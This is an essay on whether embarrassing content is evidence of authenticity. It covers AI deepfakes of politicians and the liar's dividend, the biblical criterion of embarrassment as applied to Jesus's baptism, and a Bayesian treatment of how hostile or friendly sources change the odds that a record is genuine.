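# Would anyone fake this? Unflattering content as evidence of authenticity in the age of synthetic media

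## What does "no one would fake this" assume?

The inference from embarrassment is the reasoning that a story, document or recording is probably genuine because it is too unflattering for anyone to have made up. People apply it to gossip, diaries and leaked recordings. Historians have a formal version, the criterion of embarrassment, for reports that were awkward for the people who passed them on, and courts have a related rule about statements that damage the speaker. The everyday version is harder to rely on now that AI can produce convincing recordings of things that never happened.

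On December 3, 2026, a 23-second audio clip appeared on VeniceIntel, an X account about local crime and fraud in California. In the clip, a voice that sounds like Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass says that "Los Angeles can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because people crossing the border illegally will soon replace them. MyNewsLA reported in *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) that John Alle, the founder of the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said multiple AI sources had verified it. The next day, Bass called it an AI-generated fake.

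A listener who believes the remark because it is so ugly overlooks everyone who would enjoy seeing Bass disgraced. The listener may naturally reason that Bass presents herself as a defender of the people the remark insults, so a forger who wanted to fool the public would have written something milder than the line about the gardeners. The public evidence about the clip is thin on both sides. Alle relies on unnamed AI sources, and Bass would have reason to deny the remark whether or not she made it.

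### Motive and means

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The record is unflattering: it lowers the standing of the person it shows in the eyes of its intended audience.
2. A fabricator would have had no motive to include such content.
3. Or, if someone did have a motive, they had no means of making a convincing fake.
4. So the record is probably genuine.

The argument needs only one of its two middle steps, either the motive premise (nobody wanted to make the thing) or the means premise (nobody could have made it). It breaks down when the same person or group had both the motive and the means.

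Embarrassing content supports only the motive premise. A clip of a mayor insulting immigrants is no harder to fake than a clip of the same mayor praising them, so someone who trusts a damaging video because video is hard to fake has just as good a reason to trust a flattering one. When convincing recordings were hard to forge, people could confuse the two reasons for trust and seldom be misled. The scandalous tapes they believed were usually genuine because forgery was difficult, but they could think it was because the content was embarrassing.

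Generative AI, software that produces new images, sound, video or text on request, directly undermines the premise about means. It affects the premise about motive less directly, because people need less reason to make a fake when it takes little effort. A politician's enemies have no more to gain from a disgrace than they did before voice cloning, but people who would never have hired an impersonator may now make a clip for a laugh.

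A forger who wants to humiliate someone may not need the fake to be plausible. This casts doubt on another reason some people accept the motive premise, which is that a sensible forger would expect outrageous content to be disbelieved and would choose something tamer. In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2025) imagines a fake video of a candidate committing a taboo sexual act. Such a video could hurt the candidate even if no voter believed it, because it would tie the candidate to the act in voters' minds and invite ridicule. The election case is hypothetical, but Cavedon-Taylor also points to the pornographic fakes of the singer Taylor Swift, which were too extreme for most viewers to believe and harmed her anyway.

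### Subject, source and maker

How believable the motive premise is depends on who stood to lose from the record. The subject is the person the record shows or describes, the source is whoever supplies it, and the maker is whoever produced it. These may be the same person or different people.

When a diarist confesses to cheating a friend and later hands the diary to a biographer, one person is the subject, source and maker of the confession. If the diarist invented it, they harmed themselves, so it is fair to ask why anyone would. The situation is different when a rival's staff pass a reporter a clip of a candidate sneering at voters a week before the election. All the harm falls on the candidate, and any benefit goes to the people supplying the clip. "No one would make this up" is plainly wrong here, since the rival's staff have an obvious reason to. The clip may still be genuine, but anyone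 who believes it needs a reason other than the damage it does.

The Bass clip resembles the rival's clip far more than the diary. A campaign in the same city had already made an accusation of this kind. In October 2026, mayoral candidate Nithya Raman's campaign filed ethics complaints against a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her (Seedorff, 2026, *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*).

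Genuine leaks can have the same structure. In September 2026 someone leaked audio of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and a Republican candidate for the US Senate. According to CBS News' *Trump deflects on leaked audio of Ken Paxton*, he told donors that "everybody's numbers are down" after a party convention in Dallas that had promoted his campaign. A forger with a grudge could have scripted the same embarrassing words, but people had good reason to believe this recording because the New York Times had confirmed it, as Schneider (2026) notes in *Paxton worries about drop in polling numbers after midterm GOP convention*.

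The source of a video may also not know its maker. On December 6, 2026, an X user posted a video of Vladimir Putin screaming in parliament and commented in Polish that Putin must have lost control of himself after seeing Ukraine's gains on a map. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the scene to a TikTok account that had posted it on September 9 with a label disclosing AI-generated content. The label is better evidence than the result from a detection tool, which put the likelihood of AI generation at only 64.4 percent. The TikTok user, apparently the maker, had tagged the video for viral spread, while the X user, who may have been joking, wanted to mock Putin. Even if the X user seemed sincere, that would be little evidence that the video was authentic, because honest people can pass on fakes made by strangers.

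A fabricated confession is the easiest case to get wrong. In September 2026 a video circulated in which US vice president JD Vance appears to ask for "another chance" and to admit that "things are bad". Lead Stories found in a *Fact Check* that month (2026) that the video was an AI fake, though Vance really had asked for "another chance" at a summit. On its face the video is an admission against the speaker's own interest, much like the diary. But Vance did not supply it, and inventing it did not harm whoever made it.

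The assumption that people do not say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true can help a listener decide whether to believe a speaker's words. But it takes for granted that the speaker said them, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that a disputed recording is genuine.

### What synthetic media can now produce

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not say or do. (Cavedon-Taylor uses the word more widely and includes still images.)

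Cloning a voice takes only a few seconds of recorded speech, according to Techkoll's *Så görs en falsk röst, en falsk bild och en falsk video*, a Swedish guide to how fake voices, pictures and videos are made. The guide was written by AI and reviewed by a human, and its most striking figure dates from 2023, when a Microsoft research model needed just three seconds. Any politician who has ever given an interview has therefore provided enough speech to clone their voice.

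With video, a forger can start from real footage. Lead Stories reported in a November *Fact Check* (2026) on a clip that seemed to show the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with her bare feet on a desk. Someone had put her face onto a genuine video by an adult-content creator, which supplied the feet, the desk and the movement. A forger can also invent the whole event. When the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, arrived in Fiji on October 5, 2026, a video spread that showed him collapsing face first. News footage of the arrival contained no fall, and a detection tool rated the video 98.8 percent likely to be AI-made. Lead Stories published its *Fact Check* (2026) the same day, so the fake must have been made and spread within hours.

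Accounts of how easy it is to make a convincing fake have changed quickly. Cavedon-Taylor wrote in 2025 that making good deepfakes required specialist knowledge, while sharing them was easy. By August 2026, *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), on the news site gen-ai.news, reported that the barrier to making a convincing face-swap or lip-sync, in which software matches a speaker's mouth to new words, had dropped significantly. The article was prompted by a set of clips that drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. The Zimbabwean columnist Tendai Ruben Mbofana goes further in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* (2026), writing that anyone with a smartphone can now produce flawless fakes.

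"Flawless" is probably too strong, and none of this shows exactly what a fake costs. But the Putin video is some evidence that a fake can take little money or time to make. Its apparent maker stood to gain little, as far as anyone can see, besides views on TikTok, and few people would spend much money or many days on that.

Some people remain easier to fake than others. Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, reports that deepfakes of late-night television hosts are easier to create than other deepfakes, presumably because a host sits at the same desk under the same lights every night. The means premise may keep some force for a while for private people with little footage online, but it has lost most of its force for the public figures whose embarrassing clips people argue about.

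The volume of fakes has also grown. Techkoll cites a British estimate that 8 million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from half a million two years earlier. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. His figure is rough and covers content of every sort, so it isn't the chance that a given political recording is fake.

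### The liar's dividend

Fakes that are easy to make also help people who have been caught doing something wrong. Suppose a genuine recording shows an official taking a bribe, and the official says it is a deepfake. The audience knows that deepfakes exist and that it could not easily tell one from a real recording, so a denial that would once have sounded absurd now sounds possible, and the official keeps some support they would otherwise have lost. The denial can work even if nobody has ever faked a recording of this official or anyone like them.

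The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Their *California Law Review* article *Deep Fakes* (2019) surveyed the harms of a technology that was then new. Most of those harms come from people believing fakes, but the liar's dividend arises when people disbelieve genuine records. *Deep Fakes* describes it as an easier way for liars to "avoid accountability for things that are in fact true". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, applied the idea to political scandals and tested it in experiments. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that there are still very few such experiments.

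Someone who calls a recording a deepfake is attacking the means premise by claiming that it could have been made. If the recording is damaging, they can easily supply a motive too, because every public figure has enemies. The more damaging the recording is, the more plausible a malicious forger sounds, so the same damage that made a listener think it was real can be used to argue that it is fake. Neither argument settles whether the recording is authentic. A denial is weak evidence on its own, since innocent and guilty people have the same reason to issue one.

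Mbofana writes that leaked calls in Zimbabwe have repeatedly seemed to implicate prominent people in dubious dealings, and that those people almost always blame voice cloning. He does not establish which recordings are genuine, and some of the denials may be true. A senior adviser to Paxton was vaguer, calling the leaked audio "manipulated nonsense" but, as Schneider observes, not denying that Paxton was the speaker. "Manipulated" could mean synthetic, edited or merely taken out of context, and someone who doesn't specify which can raise doubt without making a claim that anyone could check.

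### Three meanings of "unflattering"

Part of the confusion about these cases comes from the word "unflattering", which people use for different things.

"Unflattering" most often means embarrassing to the subject, which always depends on the audience. gen-ai.news described clips in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. Such statements would disgrace them among Ukrainians who support the war effort but might earn them praise in Moscow. It helps to ask who gains if the audience believes content of this kind. When the subject has opponents, the premise that no one has a motive to fake it is usually false.

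"Unflattering" can also mean embarrassing to the source. A party that releases a recording of its own leader blundering, or a company that hands over a memo admitting its own negligence, is harmed by what it discloses. These are the cases where the motive premise has real support and where the historians' and lawyers' rules properly apply. Anyone assessing the content still needs to check whether the source truly suffers the harm, and whether some less visible gain makes up for it.

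In a third use, "unflattering" means only that a picture is unpolished, such as blurry, badly lit or taken from a bad angle, and not that it shows anything disgraceful. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, relied on this meaning when he predicted, in a post about the platform's future, that creators would turn to deliberately raw and unflattering images of themselves. PetaPixel's *Instagram Head Calls Out Camera Companies for Going in the Wrong Direction* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that where everything can look perfect "imperfection becomes a signal". Engadget's *Instagram chief* summarized this as advice to post unflattering pictures as proof of being real.

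This kind of roughness is evidence only about whether someone could fake an image, not whether they would want to. It could indicate authenticity only while software was better at producing polished images than rough ones, and Mosseri went on to predict that AI would soon reproduce the imperfections too. A creator who posts a bad photograph to seem genuine also gives up very little, since seeming genuine is the goal. Mosseri suggested focusing on who posts a picture rather than on the picture itself. Tom's Guide's *Instagram says AI killed the curated feed* paraphrases this as a shift from "is this real?" to "who shared this?" For a damaging clip of somebody else, viewers need to know who made it, and the person sharing it may not be able to name the maker.

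## How do historians use embarrassment as a test, and does the test work?

Historians seldom know who first told an ancient story, but they may know a good deal about the people who passed it on. The best-known case is the gospels, four accounts of the life of Jesus known as Matthew, Mark, Luke and John. All four writers worshipped him. Most scholars think that Mark wrote first, about forty years after Jesus died, and that Matthew and Luke worked from Mark's text.

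When one of these writers reports something that makes Jesus look weak or sinful, he is describing someone else, but he still harms his own cause because he lowers the standing of his hero and the movement he belongs to. It is therefore sensible to say that no one would make up such a report, but scholars have argued for more than a century about how much that proves.

### From Schmiedel to Meier

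In 1901 Paul Wilhelm Schmiedel, a professor of theology in Zurich, built a method on this idea in "Gospels", an article for the *Encyclopaedia Biblica*. Scholars had spent decades trying to establish which gospel borrowed from which, and Schmiedel thought the problem might be insoluble. He wanted a way to recognise a true report without first tracing its source.

The conservative Princeton theologian Benjamin Warfield attacked the method in *Concerning Schmiedel's "Pillar-Passages"* (1913), but quoted Schmiedel's explanation of it at length. Schmiedel imagines a historian whose only source on a hero is a document that reveres him. The historian can't rely on the praise, because admirers might have written it whether or not it was true. But if the document also contains something that clashes with the admiration, Schmiedel reasons, the writer must have received it as settled fact, or he would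 have left it out.

Schmiedel found nine such passages and called them the "foundation-pillars" of a scientific life of Jesus. In one, Jesus objects to being called good, since only God is good. In others, he admits he does not know when the end will come, his relatives think he is out of his mind, or he cries out on the cross that God has forsaken him. Schmiedel chose only passages that at least one of Matthew, Mark and Luke had left out or altered. Mark, for example, writes that Jesus could do no mighty work in his home town of Nazareth, apart from healing a few sick people. Matthew writes instead that he did not do many mighty works there.

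Schmiedel concluded from these nine passages that Jesus had certainly existed and had been fully human. He then judged the rest of the first three gospels by them, accepting other material if it fitted their picture of Jesus and he had no other reason to doubt it.

Warfield replied that Schmiedel had been sure from the start that Jesus was merely a man and had looked for passages that agreed. He also found a place where Schmiedel seemed to abandon his own rule. Schmiedel thought the parable of the rich man and Lazarus treated poverty as a virtue in itself, and that another parable praised a dishonest steward. He considered both unworthy of Jesus, so he denied that Jesus had told them. By the reasoning behind the nine pillars, teaching that reflected so badly on Jesus should have been a good candidate for authenticity.

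Other scholars soon loosened the test. Schmiedel's brother Otto added Judas's betrayal of Jesus. Warfield objected that this was a different kind of evidence. Schmiedel had wanted statements that no worshipper could have invented because they contradicted the worship of Jesus, but someone could believe both that Jesus was divine and that one of his disciples had betrayed him. Most later uses of the test rely on this weaker kind of evidence, stories that are awkward for believers but don't contradict their beliefs.

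Scholars now usually cite the version that John P. Meier, a Catholic priest and biblical scholar, gave in the first volume of *A Marginal Jew* (1991). His criterion picks out actions and sayings of Jesus that "would have embarrassed or created difficulty for the early Church", as quoted on the biblical scholarship website Bible Odyssey. Meier argues that the early Church would hardly have troubled to create material that only embarrassed it or weakened its position in arguments with opponents. The word "only" is important because people do invent awkward stories when they benefit from them.

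Meier credited the term "embarrassment" to the Belgian theologian Edward Schillebeeckx. In *The Criterion of Embarrassment*, a blog post on the history of the idea, Tim Widowfield found that Schillebeeckx never used the full phrase. Schillebeeckx did argue that the first Christians were "really rather embarrassed by certain traditions" and passed them on anyway.

Meier claims less for the test than Schmiedel does. He uses it alongside several other criteria and expects it to apply to few passages.

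### The same rule outside biblical studies

Schmiedel said he was only doing what every critical historian does. Historians of other periods do have a similar rule. They count a statement that runs against its author's interests, vanity or loyalties as some evidence that the author wrote in good faith.

But historians can misjudge an author's interests. Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, in which Catholics killed thousands of Protestants. He may have meant this as a boast, though to a modern reader it is a terrible confession.

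Historians can also misapply the test by putting the author in the wrong group. An Athenian who speaks ill of Athenians may be attacking a rival party in the city, even if he seems to be testifying against his own side. The test is therefore safe to use only when a historian knows what effect the author wanted to have and which people he or she cared about.

Even a historian who has thought hard about forgery can be fooled. The French medievalist Marc Bloch wrote vividly about forgeries in *The Historian's Craft*. Yet in his account of the fall of France in 1940, he cited Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler three times without questioning them, according to *The Force of the Anomaly* in the London Review of Books. Rauschning was a former Nazi politician who had broken with Hitler and gone into exile, so he had an obvious motive to make Hitler look bad.

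### The baptism of Jesus

The standard example of the criterion is the baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist, a Jewish prophet who announced that God's judgment was near. John told people to repent and baptised them in the river Jordan for the forgiveness of their sins. Josephus, a first-century Jewish writer, also mentions him, so historians do not depend on Christian texts for evidence that he existed.

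The story of John baptizing Jesus was awkward for Christians in two ways. They believed that Jesus was sinless, so he did not need a ritual for the forgiveness of sins. They also believed that he was greater than John, yet in the story he comes to John as one of the crowd and submits to John's rite.

Meier (1999), in *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus*, follows the story through the four gospels:

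- Mark reports the baptism directly. As Jesus comes out of the water, a voice from heaven calls him "my beloved Son".
- Matthew adds a conversation beforehand, in which John protests that Jesus ought to be baptising him and Jesus tells him to go ahead.
- Luke describes how Herod Antipas, the ruler of Galilee, put John in prison, and only then mentions the baptism, very briefly and without saying who performed it.
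- The Gospel of John leaves the baptism out. The Baptist merely testifies that he saw the Spirit come down on Jesus.

Meier suggests that the voice in Mark may itself be the earliest attempt to reduce the embarrassment, since God makes clear which of the two men is greater. He sees a similar correction elsewhere in the Gospel of John, which reports that Jesus baptised people himself, as the Baptist had done, but denies it a little later. Meier attributes the denial to the gospel's final editor.

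Defenders of the criterion argue that the later writers probably found John's baptism of Jesus uncomfortable, because they all move away from stating it plainly. People who found it uncomfortable would not have invented it. Three of the four kept it anyway, which suggests that the story was too well known or too respected to drop. The easiest explanation for that standing is that the baptism took place. *A Marginal Jew – Retrospect and Prospect* (Meier, 1993), a lecture about Meier's book, counts Jesus's acceptance of John's baptism among the most certain things known about Jesus.

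However, the clearest signs of discomfort are in Matthew, Luke and John, who did not invent the story, since Mark's account is older than theirs. The argument therefore depends on whether Mark, or the people he heard it from, would also have been uncomfortable. Mark's account shows little sign of discomfort unless Meier is right about the voice.

A defender can find some of the missing evidence in Paul's letters, which are older than Mark's gospel and already describe Jesus as a man who knew no sin. At least some Christians therefore probably found the story difficult before Mark wrote it down. But others may not have, and any of them could have invented it.

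### Misjudging what was embarrassing

The cry from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?", was one of Schmiedel's nine pillars and long served as a prime example of the criterion. Christians believed that Jesus went willingly to a death God had planned, yet here he dies asking why God has abandoned him. Only Mark and Matthew include the cry, while Luke and John each give Jesus calmer last words.

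Meier nevertheless doubts that the criterion applies. The cry is the opening line of Psalm 22, a prayer in which an innocent man laments his suffering. All four accounts of Jesus's death allude to psalms of this kind, and Mark draws on Psalm 22 a few verses earlier, where the soldiers divide up Jesus's clothes. Jewish Christians would have recognised this venerable prayer at once. They may have understood the cry to mean that Jesus was the righteous sufferer of scripture, where a modern reader sees despair.

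If so, early Christians had a motive to invent the words and attribute them to Jesus. He may still have said them, since a dying Jew might well have prayed a psalm he knew by heart, but their awkwardness is no longer a reason to believe the report.

Jesus's cry of abandonment on the cross also shows that later omissions are a less reliable guide to what embarrassed early Christians than the baptism suggests. Luke may have left the line out because he disliked it, but his omission doesn't show how it struck those who first repeated it.

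A story can also become embarrassing with time. In his 1993 lecture, Meier describes working on three sayings in which Jesus appears to promise that the end will come within his hearers' lifetime. In one, Jesus says that some of the people standing there will not die before they see the kingdom of God arrive in power. That generation died and the end did not come. Meier expected these sayings to be his decisive evidence that Jesus predicted an imminent kingdom, because later Christians would surely not have invented a false prophecy for him.

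He changed his mind after looking at where each saying stands in its gospel and comparing all three with Paul's letters. Paul was writing to Christians who were troubled because some believers had died while they waited for Jesus to return. The three sayings answer the same worry, and Meier concluded that early Christian prophets had most likely produced them to encourage people. When the prophets first spoke, nobody could have known that the promise would fail, so they had nothing to be embarrassed about. (Meier still thinks that Jesus expected the kingdom soon, but he bases this on other sayings, such as "Thy kingdom come" in the Lord's Prayer.)

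Meier presents the episode as a success for the criteria, which he says can "turn the smug critic around 180 degrees". It does show that a scholar who applies them carefully can reach a conclusion he did not want, which is a fair answer to the charge that they only confirm what their users already believe. But the criterion of embarrassment had led him to the wrong conclusion, and he corrected it using evidence about the needs of the people who told the story.

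The usual reply to this objection is that scholars should rely only on cases where the ancient writers themselves reveal their discomfort, as Matthew does with the baptism. This is much better than guessing from modern taste, but it can still go wrong. In a story found only in Mark, Jesus heals a blind man with saliva. At first the man sees people who look like trees, and he sees clearly only after Jesus touches him a second time. Matthew and Luke leave the story out, which scholars have taken as a sign that it embarrassed them. Bible Odyssey argues that nothing suggests it embarrassed Mark, who seems to use the half-healed man to represent the disciples' incomplete faith.

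### Who might have wanted the story

The blind man also illustrates a second objection, that an awkward detail may serve a purpose. The criterion assumes that early Christians shared one set of interests. If they were divided, a story that hurt some of them could have helped others.

Peter's denial of Jesus is a good test case. On the night of Jesus's arrest, Peter, the leading disciple, says three times that he does not know him. Wilhelm Heitmüller, a German theologian whom Warfield quotes, thought in 1912 that a community which saw Peter as its chief apostle could not have invented this. Schillebeeckx later asked what motive the Church could have had for inventing a story so damaging to its first leaders.

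A reader who commented on Widowfield's post argues that Mark's gospel came from followers of Paul, who had quarrelled with the other leaders, and that its author wanted to make the disciples look bad. If that is right, its author is like the Athenian who insults Athenians of another party.

The best answer to the theory that Peter's enemies invented his denial is that his admirers told the story too. Matthew, who has Jesus call Peter the rock on which he will build his church, includes the denial. So do Luke and John, and Schillebeeckx notes that the gospels gradually soften the episode but never omit it. Admirers could have repeated an invented story, since Mark's gospel was an authority for Matthew and Luke, but anyone who holds this theory must now explain why they repeated it as well as why Peter's enemies invented it.

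The same reasoning applies to Jesus's baptism. Followers of John the Baptist might have liked a story in which Jesus came to their master as a penitent, but it is harder to see why Christians would have adopted that story from them unless they already believed it.

### From an old story to a true one

If a writer really found a story awkward and had no use for it, he probably didn't make it up. The story could still be false, because someone else may have made it up before it reached him.

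In the passage Warfield quotes, Schmiedel treats an origin "in real tradition" as certain and goes straight on to call the contents worthy of belief. J. M. Robertson, a British writer who thought Jesus was a myth, accused him in *Pagan Christs* (1911) of leaping from the credible to the demonstrably historical. Robertson's theory has few defenders, but his criticism of Schmiedel's logic is sound.

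Heitmüller saw the difficulty more clearly. He estimated that the stories were passed on by word of mouth for thirty or forty years before anyone wrote them down, and argued that even the earliest written sources reveal only what Christians believed about Jesus by then. Belief in the resurrection would have coloured memories from the beginning, perhaps even those of the disciples who had known Jesus.

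Heitmüller thought awkward material overcame this obstacle, because the community's faith could not have produced stories that conflicted with it. This argument is reasonable if a story would have been awkward for every group of Christians who might have started it, but for most stories nobody knows enough about the earliest groups to tell.

Widowfield suggests that the later gospel writers may not have felt much embarrassment about the baptism. They had received it as part of the faith and needed to fit it into their own theology, so they kept it as a matter of belief, whether or not it had happened. On this view, the changes in Matthew and Luke are evidence only that the baptism was already an established part of the story.

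It is also unclear why anyone would keep an embarrassing story. Luke left out the cry from the cross, so he could presumably have left out the baptism too. Bible Odyssey points out that Matthew and Luke also kept other material that should have troubled them, including the failings of the disciples. Perhaps these stories did not embarrass them as much as scholars suppose.

Heitmüller answered that the early Christians respected what their predecessors had told them. Schillebeeckx similarly thought that a gospel writer who hands on something at odds with his own theology is deferring to a revered tradition. This is plausible, and it fits the baptism well, because Matthew and Luke plainly wanted to soften the story but did not feel able to delete it.

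The test works only for stories too awkward for believers to have invented, but not so awkward that they stopped repeating them. The most damaging stories about Jesus, if there were any, may have disappeared. Meier accepts that relatively little in the gospels meets the criterion.

### The quarrel over "authenticity"

Some scholars now reject any attempt to sort gospel stories into authentic and inauthentic. The best-known statement of this view is *Jesus, Criteria, and the Demise of Authenticity*, a collection that Chris Keith and Anthony Le Donne edited in 2012. It includes Rafael Rodríguez's essay on embarrassment, whose subtitle includes the phrase "the failure of historical authenticity". Two years earlier, Dale Allison published a chapter called *How to Marginalize the Traditional Criteria of Authenticity*.

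According to Keith, in *The Narratives of the Gospels and the Historical Jesus*, the contributors to the 2012 volume agreed that the criteria no longer worked as scholars had traditionally used them. They disagreed about why, and about whether to repair the criteria or give them up.

Keith argues that the scholars who assembled the separate criteria into a standard procedure in the 1950s and 1960s took their picture of the gospels from form criticism, a German school of the early twentieth century. Form critics thought that stories about Jesus had circulated as short, separate units before the gospel writers joined them together. If so, a historian could take a unit out of its gospel, remove what the Church had added and recover something close to the original event.

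Keith thinks memory does not work like this. He draws on the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who argued in the 1920s that people always recall the past through the concerns of the present. In Keith's view, the first disciples were already interpreting Jesus when they remembered him, so their memories never contained pure fact separate from interpretation. He wants historians to start from the gospels as they stand and ask what sort of past could have led early Christians to see Jesus as they did.

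Tobias Hägerland replied in 2015 that several criteria are older than form criticism, citing Schmiedel's work. He conceded that "authentic" cannot mean free of interpretation, but argued that the criteria remain useful if scholars use the idea cautiously. Robert Webb has said that the results are only ever more or less probable. Keith answers that he was never writing about where each criterion came from, and that weaker claims do not fit the logic of a method built to get behind the texts. He also asks whether his critics really believe that nobody in the past hundred years was careful enough.

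Keith's criticism seems right about Schmiedel, who wanted to judge single passages without having to understand the documents around them. It does less to weaken the case for the baptism. "John baptised Jesus" is a claim about an event, and it can be more or less probable even if every witness remembered the event through faith. The best argument for it also resembles what Keith recommends, since historians start with four writers who interpret the same story differently and try to explain why it troubled them.

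Meier takes a more hopeful view of the debate over method. He agrees that some criteria have fared badly. For instance, scholars once thought that a saying that translates easily into Aramaic, the language Jesus spoke, probably came from him, but many of his early followers spoke Aramaic too. Meier thinks the criterion of embarrassment survived because debate forced scholars to define it more precisely. They now separate it from the criterion of discontinuity, which favours material unlike both the Judaism of Jesus's day and the early Church. Jesus's baptism fails the discontinuity test, since John and the Church both baptised people, so the case for its authenticity depends largely on embarrassment.

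### What careful users require

A historian using this test carefully needs evidence of what the source was trying to do from somewhere other than the awkward passage. Schmiedel was weak on this. He inferred from the gospels that their writers revered Jesus as more than human, then declared that certain passages in the same gospels clashed with that reverence. But the writers included those passages, so perhaps their reverence had room for a Jesus who did not know the date of the end. Paul's letters help because they show what some Christians believed before any of the gospels existed, as do Matthew's changes to Mark, which show what one early reader wanted to fix.

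The other requirement is support from evidence of a different kind, and historians can easily count the same witness several times when they look for it. Matthew, Mark and Luke all report the baptism, but if Matthew and Luke took the story from Mark, they add nothing to his testimony that it happened.

Jesus's baptism by John also has some support that doesn't depend on embarrassment. John baptised people and warned them of a coming judgment, and the early Church also baptised people and expected a judgment. Meier argues that the practice probably passed from John through Jesus to the Church, and that Jesus kept John's belief that God would soon come to judge. If Jesus began as a follower of John, John probably baptised him.

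## How much should unflattering content change the odds that a record is genuine?

The argument about Jesus's baptism depends on how likely Mark's gospel was to contain such an awkward story if the baptism happened, and how likely it was to contain the story if somebody invented it. The criterion of embarrassment addresses only the second likelihood. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, requires both, as well as an estimate of how likely the record was to be genuine before anyone considered whether it was embarrassing.

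The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the odds that a recording is genuine are 3 to 1, there are three chances that it is genuine for every chance that it is fake, which is a probability of 75 percent. Even odds, or 1 to 1, are 50 percent. In this form the rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(unflattering | genuine) / P(unflattering | fabricated)

"Odds before" means the odds that the record is genuine, given everything known about it except that it is unflattering. P(unflattering | genuine) is the share of genuine records from this kind of source that are unflattering, and P(unflattering | fabricated) is the same share among fakes. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. It measures how much more probable unflattering content is in a genuine record than in a fabricated one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the record is genuine, and a ratio below 1 lowers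 them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". A shocking remark therefore changes the odds that a record is genuine only if such remarks appear at different rates in genuine and forged records. If politicians almost never say anything so ugly, but forgers make them say it just as rarely, the ugliness is no evidence either way.

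The starting odds should reflect how often similar records turn out to be genuine, much as a doctor considers how common a disease is before reading a patient's test results. A viewer can easily count the same fact twice. If the starting odds are based on how often leaked scandal clips have proved genuine, they already account for the scandal, and the viewer shouldn't adjust for it again.

### Friendly and hostile sources

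The numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose a political party's press office releases a recording that makes the party's leader look bad. Perhaps 10 percent of the genuine recordings it releases do this, because the staff misjudge them or because reporters already have copies. If the office faked recordings, perhaps 1 percent of the fakes would make the leader look bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. If the odds that the recording was genuine were even before, they are now 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent.

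Friends seldom release embarrassing material, and embarrassment is evidence of authenticity only because they invent it even less often. A small rise in unflattering fakes can therefore weaken that evidence considerably. Suppose 10 percent of the genuine records that friends release are unflattering, compared with 1 percent of the fakes. Unflattering content would then multiply the odds that a record is genuine by 10, turning even odds into 10 to 1. If press offices sometimes fake a small blunder to make a leader seem human, the share of fakes that are unflattering might rise to 5 percent. Most fakes would still be flattering, but unflattering content would now only double the odds, turning even odds into 2 to 1.

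Now suppose the recording comes from the leader's opponents. They have hours of genuine footage and choose what to leak, so perhaps 60 percent of the genuine clips they release are unflattering, compared with 90 percent of their fakes. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. If the clip was equally likely to be genuine or fake beforehand, its unflattering content lowers the chance that it is genuine from 50 to 40 percent, whereas such content made the press office's recording more credible.

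If the opponents released genuine footage at random, only 10 percent of it might be unflattering. The ratio would then be 0.10 / 0.90, and an unflattering clip that started at even odds would have a 10 percent chance of being genuine. Selective leaking brings the ratio closer to 1 because it makes the genuine clips more like the fakes. If the opponents released only damaging material, real or fake, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the damage would be no evidence either way. A candidate who calls a clip fake because it is what the other side would want is therefore also making a weak argument, since the other side would want a genuine clip like that too.

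Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is paid to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, and who can make only true statements but can choose which ones to make. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. According to MinibearRex's 2011 summary of the essay, a buyer who can't see the box should also consider what the arguer could have mentioned but didn't. Similarly, if an opponent has an hour of audio and releases only a twelve-second insult, the rest of the recording may matter more than the insult.

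A hostile source can also mix real material with fakes. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes how someone stole the journalist David Satter's emails. CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, then published a selection of them with deliberate falsifications. In a Munk School press release, the researcher John Scott-Railton says such leaks "plant fakes in a forest of facts" to make the fakes credible.

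Odds calculated for a whole collection would be misleading if applied to its damaging records. Suppose a leaker publishes 200 emails, of which 190 are genuine and 10 are fake. If 10 percent of the genuine emails and 90 percent of the fakes are damaging, then 19 genuine emails and 9 fakes are damaging. A random check would find that about 95 percent of the emails are genuine, but almost a third of the damaging ones, which are the ones that make news, are fake.

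### When the maker is unknown

Often nobody knows whether a friend or an enemy made a recording, as with the audio of Karen Bass. P(unflattering | fabricated) is then an average over everyone who might have faked it. Suppose that 90 percent of hostile fakes and 1 percent of friendly fakes are unflattering, and that 10 percent of genuine records are. The result depends on how many of the fakes come from hostile makers:

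| Share of fakes from hostile makers | Share of all fakes that are unflattering | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being genuine, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 0.43 | 30% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.22 | 18% |

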